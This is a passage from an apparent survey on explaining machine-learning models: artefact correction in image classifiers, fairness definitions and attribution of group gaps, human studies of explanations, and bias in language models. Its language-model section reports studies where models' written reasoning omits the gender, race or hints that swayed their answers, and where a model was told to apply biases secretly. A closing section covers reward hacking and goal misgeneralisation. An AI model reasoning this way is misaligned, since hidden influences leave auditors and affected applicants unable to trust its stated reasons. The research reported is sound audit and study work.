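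To test the corrections, they added a black circular border, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanoma pictures in the skin data. They then measured accuracy on clean test pictures and on the same pictures with the border added to all. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, while ViT is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean pictures, then on bordered ones.

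| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.27 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| ClArC penalty | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.31 |
| ClArC projection | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| ClArC projection, only where needed | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.30 |

In VGG-16, the projection halved accuracy on clean pictures. Pahde and colleagues call such losses "collateral damage", which occurs when valid concepts overlap with the artefact's direction. The version in the last row avoided almost all of this damage by projecting only when a condition holds, for instance when the concept vector indicates that the artefact is present.

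The pixel penalty in the table used exact outlines of the border. With outlines computed automatically from the concept vector, VGG-16 did equally well on bordered pictures (0.73), but ResNet-50 reached only 0.43 instead of 0.51. Automatic outlines can therefore save much of the marking, but some networks perform worse with them.

The vision transformer results support the warning from Anders and colleagues. The ClArC penalty reduced the model's measured sensitivity to the border from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on bordered pictures rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. An auditor who checked only the sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had fixed the model. The network may have carried information about the border in directions that the vector did not cover.

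Even a correction that works covers only the artefact that someone has named. While looking for the hospitals' colour cast in Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy had instead grouped a few pictures with a black bar across them, all from the healthy class. In the blond dataset, it grouped people by the colour of the background. A penalty on the colour cast or on gender would not have targeted either feature, and the group accuracies would not have measured them because the researchers had no labels for them.

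## Can explanations show that a scoring model treats groups unfairly?

A model that scores people for credit, bail, jobs or medical care can use a proxy, such as postcode for race, and stay accurate on fresh data, unlike a model that relies on an artefact. Accuracy therefore can't show whether the model is fair, and judging that requires choosing among several definitions of fairness.

### Definitions of fairness, and what an attribution leaves out

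Let Ŷ be the model's decision, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, and let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds compares only people whose outcomes would be the same. Those who would repay must have the same approval rate in both groups, and so must those who would default:

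P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group 0 would repay, but only 40 of 100 in group 1. A perfect predictor approves all those who would repay and nobody else, which satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. If the lender approves 50 from each group instead, it must refuse at least 10 people in group 0 who would repay and approve at least 10 in group 1 who would default. If it makes only these mistakes, the approval rates match but equalised odds fails, because in group 0 only 50 of the 60 people who would repay get a loan, while in group 1 all 40 do.

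Another criterion, sufficiency, requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and that refused applicants would also have repaid at the same rate in both groups. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, point out that a model generally cannot satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency all at once, so choosing between them is an ethical decision. Critics of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely US defendants are to reoffend, said it produced more false alarms for ethnic minorities. This complaint concerns equalised odds, so satisfying demographic parity or sufficiency would not resolve it.

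Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced it, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the condition as

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's other features and U for background factors that neither X nor A causes. Ŷₐ′(U) is the decision the same person would have received if the protected attribute A had been a′ instead of a. The condition requires that this change not affect the decision.

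An attribution for one refused applicant divides the score among features such as income and postcode, but it doesn't contain the information needed to check demographic parity, equalised odds or counterfactual fairness. To check demographic parity, an auditor needs the approval rates of both groups. Equalised odds also requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender seldom knows about people it refused. Counterfactual fairness requires an account of how the applicant's job, income or address would have differed had they belonged to the other group.

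### Dividing a gap among features

Attributions become more useful when they explain the difference between groups instead of one person's score. Suppose a lender computes

score = 0.4·income + 0.6·postcode

with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. Two groups of equal size both have a mean income of 0.5, but the mean postcode value is 0.7 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. The mean scores are 0.62 and 0.38, a gap of 0.24.

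For a weighted sum like this, if absent features take random values from other applicants, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and the overall mean. An average member of group 1 gets 0.4 · (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for income and 0.6 · (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.12 for postcode, while an average member of group 0 gets 0 for income and +0.12 for postcode. Postcode therefore accounts for the whole gap of 0.24. Group membership gets no attribution because it is not an input, so an auditor who looked only for race would find nothing wrong.

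Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, extended this division to any model f. They replace the model's output with

g(x, a) = f(x) · (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

where p(a) is the share of people in group a. The output counts as positive for group 0 and negative for group 1, and dividing by p(a) prevents the larger group from counting more. They compute Shapley values for g and average them over everyone. The resulting feature shares Φᵢ add up to the gap:

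Σ Φᵢ = E[f(x) | a = 0] − E[f(x) | a = 1]

In the lending example, g averages 2·0.62 = 1.24 for group 0 and −2·0.38 = −0.76 for group 1. The mean of these is 0.24, which equals 0.62 − 0.38, as it should. A similar construction works for equalised odds.

Begley and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, but it also contributed substantially to the gap between men and women. They then retrained the model so that its output no longer depended on sex. The contribution of sex to the gap fell to zero, as it should for an unused feature, but the gap itself only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, because marital status and family relationship now acted as proxies for sex. The original and retrained models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases.

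A different correction, aimed at the gap itself, brought the model close to demographic parity, partly by using sex to cancel out the effect of marital status. The lender could do the same by adding 0.24 to the score of everyone in group 1. Group membership would then have a share of −0.24, postcode's share would stay at +0.24, and the gap would be zero.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) warns that low importance of the protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness. Some of the 175 articles it examined treat low importance as a guarantee of demographic parity. The two results above illustrate the warning, since the census model without sex had a large gap even though sex had low importance, while the corrected model used sex and had almost no gap.

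### When the division misleads

The division also depends on which output it explains. An older approach compares each feature's average attribution between the groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits this approach to a 2020 paper by Lundberg and proves that it can fail as a test of demographic parity. The distribution of the model's output can differ between the groups even if every feature's attributions are distributed identically in both.

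For example, suppose a score is income plus savings, where each is either +1 or −1, equally often in both groups. Income and savings are always equal in group 0 and always opposite in group 1. Each feature's attributions look the same in both groups. The average score is also 0 in both, but individual scores are 2 or −2 in group 0 and always 0 in group 1. A lender that approves only scores above 1 will approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Applying Begley and colleagues' method to the approvals instead of the scores reveals this 0.5 gap in approval rates and assigns 0.25 to each feature.

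To divide the gap, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues first measure how much each group contributes to an outcome such as the acceptance rate, then split each group's contribution among the features. They also provide a statistical test of whether a feature contributes differently to the two groups. They applied five attribution rules, including Shapley's, to the same census data and used the majority result. Under most of the rules, age and working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

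This last finding is hard to reconcile with Begley and colleagues' result, in which marital status widened a gap that favours men. The methods define a feature's contribution differently, so both results could be calculated correctly. But a company checking whether marital status hurt women would get opposite answers from the two methods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes such disagreement as a general problem with explaining opaque models. It also cites evidence that LIME and SHAP explanations can be less faithful for some groups, so an auditor might miss unfairness towards those groups.

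Researchers have also shown that the party being audited can manipulate explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes this as a structural risk of all explanations produced after training. The total gap is a useful safeguard because anyone with the decisions and group memberships can calculate it without an explanation. Begley and colleagues note that their feature shares must add up to this total, so shifting shares between features cannot remove the gap.

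### From a gap to a judgement

Suppose everyone agrees that postcode causes the gap of 0.24. Postcode might predict default because a large local employer has closed, or because banks refused loans to the area for decades and left its residents without savings. The model, the gap and the way the gap is divided among the features are the same in both cases, but many people would judge the two cases differently.

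Some definitions of fairness include this judgement. Conditional demographic parity requires parity only among people who share the same values of the "resolving variables", which are features whose influence on the decision does not count as unfair. An attribution cannot show which features should be resolving variables, yet the choice can change the result. If postcode is a resolving variable and income is unrelated to both group and postcode, the lender's model has no unfair gap, but if postcode is not a resolving variable, the whole 0.24 gap counts as unfair.

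People do not always prefer parity. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) asked 85 participants to rate three models for two groups with different results. One model raised both groups to the better group's level, one put both at the average, and one kept the difference. When the difference seemed to have a legitimate cause, participants often judged parity unfair and thought keeping the difference was fairer.

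Deck and colleagues criticise the opposite assumption, that ignoring a protected attribute is always fair. In their example, applicants who can afford tutoring and repeat attempts at an admission test may score higher than equally able applicants who cannot, so the same score can predict different college results for different groups. A model that is given the applicant's group can account for this, and removing the attribute could make its predictions less fair.

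The direction of a feature's effect also matters when deciding what to change. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues consider a case in which income raises the acceptance rate of both men and women, but raises men's more. Reducing the role of income narrows the gap but lowers both rates, so women end up worse off. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its role narrows the gap and raises women's rate. They report each feature's contribution to each group separately because a single figure for its share of the gap would not distinguish these cases.

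### Would the decision change if only the sex were different?

A simple way to check an individual decision is to change the applicant's sex in the data and run the model again. If the decision changes, the model uses sex directly. We can conclude less if the decision stays the same. The lender's model, for example, passes this test for every applicant because it doesn't receive group membership.

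*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a man who has a 60% chance of getting a loan. Would his chance be the same if he were a woman? Prejudice affects women's job opportunities, so his female counterpart would probably have a different income. Changing his sex but not his income therefore compares him with someone who is not his counterpart.

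A counterfactual check therefore starts from a causal model, which specifies which features affect which others. Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers a person's postcode value by 0.4, because landlords discriminate. An applicant from group 1 has an income of 0.5, a postcode value of 0.3 and a score of 0.38. The check proceeds as follows:

1. Work out the background factors. Without the effect of discrimination, the applicant's postcode value would be 0.7.
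2. Change the group from 1 to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group. The postcode value becomes 0.7 and the score 0.62.

If the lender approves scores above 0.5, the decision changes and the model fails. But the same data could also have arisen if group membership has no effect on where people live, and both depend on the country a family came from. Changing only the group then leaves the postcode value at 0.3 and the score at 0.38, and the model passes. An auditor who has only the lender's records may be unable to tell which causal model is right.

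Even a correct causal model leaves choices open. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Deck and colleagues cite a deeper objection by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that sex can be changed on its own. In their view, many features that a causal diagram treats as effects of sex are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman.

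Another objection is that the definition is too strict. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives the example of visual impairment. A prediction that depends on how well someone can see would change if a visually impaired person had no impairment, so it violates counterfactual fairness even where people would intuitively consider it fair.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) questions whether counterfactual fairness adds much to demographic parity. In a simple case, if changing a person's group never changes the decision about them, decisions depend only on background factors. If these factors are distributed equally in both groups, the approval rates must be equal too. The model in the example could satisfy counterfactual fairness despite a gap in approval rates only because a background factor, the country of origin,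 differed between the groups.

### Do explanations help people notice an unfair model?

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person who sees the model's recommendation and perhaps an explanation. This protects applicants only if the person notices unfairness and acts on it. *Explaining Models* (2019), an early study using the COMPAS data, found that explanations of individual cases helped people spot unequal treatment, while general descriptions of the model made people more confident that they understood it and more inclined to consider it fair.

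*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested direct and proxy bias separately. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. One version of the study gave the model and the participants each applicant's gender. The other gave them the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

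When the chart included gender, participants' ratings of the model's fairness fell by 0.89 points. When it included university, they rose by 0.11, which was not statistically significant. So the explanations exposed direct bias but not bias through the proxy. Both versions made participants' own decisions less fair. The ratio of women's to men's approval rates fell by 0.13 with gender and by 0.10 with university. Some participants adopted the model's bias, saying, for instance, that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

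Their accuracy rose slightly because they followed the biased model. The researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so the model's bias led to more correct answers, and the rise doesn't show better judgement. A real lender with biased records could be misled in the same way.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model was biased and showed some of them which universities were mostly attended by women. Among participants who had both the charts and this information, fairness ratings fell by 0.66 and the approval ratio rose by 0.16. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of participants who had neither, so the information seems to have only offset the harm from the charts.

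Accurate information can also distract from unfairness. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time, but the model's 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive without that comparison. They showed eight of the model's predictions to 83 people. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic facts about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third also saw charts of the candidate's features and examples of similar candidates.

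Participants given the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions. In the condition with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the others. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed what the model relied on, so their result isn't evidence against attributions in general. But it shows that a detailed explanation may reassure people even when it omits the one fact they need.

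A more direct approach is to show people the fairness figures. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a dashboard that displays four fairness measures for any group the user selects, for a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They tested the dashboard on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, using synthetic data with known biases. Of the 70 people, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice, 14 gave unclear answers and 14 were wrong.

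But few of them understood the measures well. The median score on a test of the measures was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and people who scored higher were no more likely to identify the right group. Their confidence in their understanding correlated weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). The dashboard marks low scores, so users can find the worst-off group without knowing what those scores mean, but they would need to know this to decide which measure matters or whether a gap is acceptable.

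The most encouraging result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 48 people granted or denied parole to fictional candidates under three conditions: without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of how each feature contributed to the AI's ethnic bias. Each person completed all three, in varying order. The researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates each person denied parole, regardless of which was larger. The gap averaged 27.1 percentage points without AI and 14.4 with both AI advice and the chart.

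However, participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts. Small samples produce large differences by chance. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has no racial bias, but with only four candidates of each race, the two denial rates will usually differ. The last column below gives the average difference that coin tosses would produce.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured difference (points) | Difference from coin tosses (points) |
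|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

The measured values are almost the same as coin tosses would give. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but this comparison suggests that they did. The fall from 27.1 to 14.4 is therefore no evidence that the charts made people fairer. The advice was also simulated and the charts were drawn from random numbers, so the study could not test whether people can use an explanation to find a real model's bias.

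### Explanations and the law

Discrimination law covers both the outcomes of decisions and how they are made. Goyal and colleagues note that US law forbids lenders to consider gender, and that an approval rate for one group below four-fifths of another group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. The postcode model complies with the ban because its inputs include no protected attribute, but it could easily fail the four-fifths test, which an auditor can check from approval figures alone.

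The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Verheyden and colleagues point out that this affects hiring. They argue that a confident user who has not understood the fairness measures does not provide meaningful oversight. Deck and colleagues quote a 2019 paper that found a gap in the "right to explanation", because the regulations of the time did not specify what makes an explanation valid. An average applicant from group 1 could be told accurately that their postcode lowered their score by 0.12 and still not learn that the two groups' scores differ by 0.24.

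## Can explanations reveal and reduce bias in language models?

A language model can read a whole résumé or loan application instead of a fixed list of features, and it can write out reasons for its decision. An auditor can therefore check two kinds of explanation, the model's written reasons and the activations it computes while reading. The auditor needs no special tools to read the written reasons, but they help only if they mention what influenced the decision.

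### Social cues missing from the written reasons

Many models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step argument, before they answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether these arguments reveal social bias. They adapted 2,592 questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), each about two people or groups who differ in one attribute, such as race, gender or income. The text does not settle the answer, but Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence, such as something each person said or did. A biased model could then choose by stereotype and give the added detail as its reason. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) report in *Walk the Talk?* that some explanations did mask the models' social bias in this way.

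Matton and colleagues show the pattern with a question about two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the other applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender.

To measure this, they compare two numbers for each fact in a question. The first is how far the model's answers shift when the fact is changed or removed. The second is the share of explanations that present the fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all the facts. One question, for example, describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's results were:

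| Fact in the question | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| One man asks for help, the other checks the oven | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Both signed up for a bake sale | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One man is rich, the other has a low income | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation here is −0.5. The published score is −0.34 because the researchers' statistical model also draws on the other questions. But the hidden influence mostly made GPT-4o more cautious. It almost always answered "undetermined" when the question mentioned income, and often picked the man asking for help when the question did not mention it. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training. An explanation can therefore omit a social cue without hiding a stereotype, so an auditor has to look at how the answer changed.

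Over 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, repeated the test on 100 questions with newer open models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma 4 12B 0.62. They measured the shift in answers slightly differently, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away.

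Luo and colleagues also propose a remedy in which a second model deletes every fact that the first model's explanation did not cite as a reason, and the first model then answers the shortened question. In the nursing example, the second model would delete gender. This reduced the number of influential but rarely mentioned facts from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, but did not reduce it for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different facts each time. The method also keeps any proxy that the explanation does cite as a reason, such as a women's college.

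### Hints, and what an omission proves

Other experiments replace the social cue with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that the user favours option B. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend partly on who or what judges the reasoning. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

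*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that instructing them to report hints raised the rate at which they acknowledged hints from 20.7% to 100%. But the models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. That figure may be too high, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also occur when a model says there is no hint.

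Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, because a short text cannot report everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance was close to 0.9 at k = 16 when the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor. When hints were hidden in metadata, extra samples hardly raised it.

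The objection to the word "unfaithful" is reasonable, but it should give an auditor little reassurance. If every explanation had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentions it would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. An auditor who reads only one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. Something similar may happen in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same résumé under two names. For "Tamika Williams", the model described the government experience as transferable in its reasoning and recommended an interview. For "Todd Baker", it counted the same experience against him and recommended rejection. In this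 setting, 63 résumés got different decisions depending on the candidate's race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged either.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for hidden biases in hiring, lending and university admissions. One model proposes attributes that might affect decisions, and software creates two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. If the attribute has no effect, decisions should flip equally often in both directions. The method reports a hidden bias if decisions flip significantly more often in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

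Across seven models, the hidden biases shifted acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. The method also found attributes nobody had specified in advance, such as a formal writing style in loan applications. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret ones and correctly left out all the open ones.

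Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest hidden biases, partly because it often commented on applicants' demographics. But it sometimes called them irrelevant, and the method counts even that as mentioning them. The method could therefore miss a bias that the model explicitly denies in its reasoning.

Written reasoning exposes some bias. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found stereotypes significantly more often in the reasoning behind wrong BBQ answers than behind right ones. However, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6 across five models. Auditors can use biased reasoning to decide what to investigate, but they can't conclude that a model's answers are unbiased because its reasoning looks neutral.

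### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Researchers can look for bias in a model's activations without relying on the model's explanations of its own behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as they matched profession.

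Their method, SHIFT, first splits the activations into features with sparse autoencoders. It then estimates each feature's effect on the classifier's loss m for a biography x:

effect = m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

A large positive value means the classifier does worse without the feature. This step picked out 67 features. The researchers read the texts on which each one was most active, looked at the words it made more likely, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, many of them related to gender. They set all 55 to zero and, in another version, also retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

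The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in that column.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
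| 55 features deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Deleted, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns also imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After the deletion, these figures were about 92% and 84%. Marks and colleagues therefore removed most of the bias, but the classifier became less accurate for male professors and female nurses. Retraining recovered part of that loss without bringing back the reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data.

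The result nearly matches a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the method used no such data. However, the researchers had created the link with gender themselves, so they knew what to look for when they read the features. The experiment also covered only two professions and a very small model.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated SHIFT's gender and profession task on three language models with a newer way of selecting features and got results comparable to SHIFT's. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised in rare concepts and reported a 12.5% improvement in worst-group accuracy over SHIFT with ordinary autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the task into an automated test of autoencoders. If an autoencoder puts gender and profession into separate features, deleting the gender features should make the classifier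 better at recognising professions.

### Neutralising race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks applied a related idea to much larger models that screened real résumés for IT jobs. They changed only the name and pronouns and compared how often each version got an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

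With simple prompts, these instructions seemed to work. The gap between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

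GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in favour of Black and female candidates when they had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short argument first, but returned when the prompt also specified candidates from the top 10%. They always favoured the same groups, even when the company description didn't include the passages about diversity.

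That direction does not hold for all models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, and its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61. Its 2026 model showed no racial gap. An employer who changes models therefore has to test for bias again.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. For race, they averaged each layer's activations over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, scaled by how much each activation normally varies, gives a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation vector v with the same kind of projection as ClArC:

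v′ = v − (u·v − b)·u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If the averages are 3 and 1, for example, every vector gets the value 2 along u. They did the same for gender, at every layer and every word or word fragment. Simply setting the value to zero had severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

With this change, the gaps were typically below 1 point and never above 2.5. The directions came from short, artificial scenarios, but the effect carried over to real résumés and unfamiliar prompts. It also carried over to a less direct signal of race. The researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college or from a mostly white university in the same city. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black college, and the same edit greatly reduced the gap.

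The table shows the loss in general knowledge from the edit, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the share of candidates accepted under realistic prompts before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU (%) | Candidates accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

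The loss of knowledge was small except in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can hardly explain the rise of 13.5 points in Gemma 3 12B. If two groups are equal in size, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower rate lifts the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more likely to accept candidates from both groups, so an employer would need to check whether it still selects suitable people.

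### What a deletion can miss

Swapping names cannot detect a proxy that stays the same in both versions, and neither can changing only the applicant's sex in the lender's data. If a language model computed the lender's score and represented postcode at right angles to race, neutralising race would leave the gap between the groups unchanged. The college experiment is encouraging because it involved a proxy, but it tested only four institutions, and real applicants differ in many other ways.

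A single direction may also fail to capture the attribute. Two activations might behave like income and savings in the earlier example, always equal in one group and always opposite in the other. Both groups then have the same averages, so there is no difference vector to neutralise, but the product of the two activations still identifies the group every time.

A change in a model's output also does not prove that the information has gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of making Llama-2-7B treat a person as the other gender. Adding a vector to the activations made words for the new gender more likely in 92.6% of cases. But a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the change. The best method lowered the classifier's accuracy to 63.3%, but it also lowered accuracy in recognising professions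 by 6.7 points. Adding a vector is a different operation from setting both groups to a midpoint, so these figures do not apply to the hiring models. But they show why an auditor should train a new classifier on the edited activations as well as look at the decisions.

Deleting features by name is also risky because the name may be wrong. A feature labelled "female" might also respond to descriptions of patient care, and deleting it would remove legitimate evidence that a person is a nurse. A feature with a harmless label might encode gender in texts that nobody checked. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated autoencoder features as easier to interpret than single neurons, but a feature can seem clear and still have the wrong name. The autoencoders also failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so the researchers could not inspect that part.

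The balanced biographies were a check on the feature names, because deleting the wrong features would have left the gender score high or lowered the profession score. Someone who uses SHIFT because no balanced data exist cannot run this check. A few dozen biographies of male nurses and female professors might be enough for a rough test, even if they were too few to train a new classifier.

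## Does the loss or reward produce the behaviour its designers intended?

The classifier for professors and nurses learned gender because its training labels matched gender and profession equally well. The same kind of ambiguity arises when a program learns from a reward instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise the total reward.

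Two faults can lead to behaviour that the designers did not intend. The designers may reward the wrong behaviour, as they did with the network that played pinball by nudging the table. Or the reward may be right, but the agent learns to pursue something that was only correlated with it in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one of their examples, the game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward only for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that just ran to the right earned as much reward as one that looked for the coin.

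A faulty reward needs correcting, while a misgeneralised goal calls for more varied training, so it matters which of them has occurred. Explanations of the reward and of the agent should differ as follows:

| | Faulty reward | Misgeneralised goal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the reward | It depends on something the designers did not want to reward | It depends on what the designers wanted to reward |
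| Explanation of the agent | It depends on what the reward pays for | It depends on something that accompanied the reward in training |
| Behaviour in a changed environment | The agent usually still earns a high reward | The agent acts competently but earns little |

A heatmap of the agent may look odd whether the reward is wrong or the agent failed to learn it, so the heatmap alone can't show which happened. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning the reward separately from the policy. One advantage they mention is that developers can then check whether each matches the user's intentions.

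Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation without referring to any explanation. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces in a new environment. The policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward there and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

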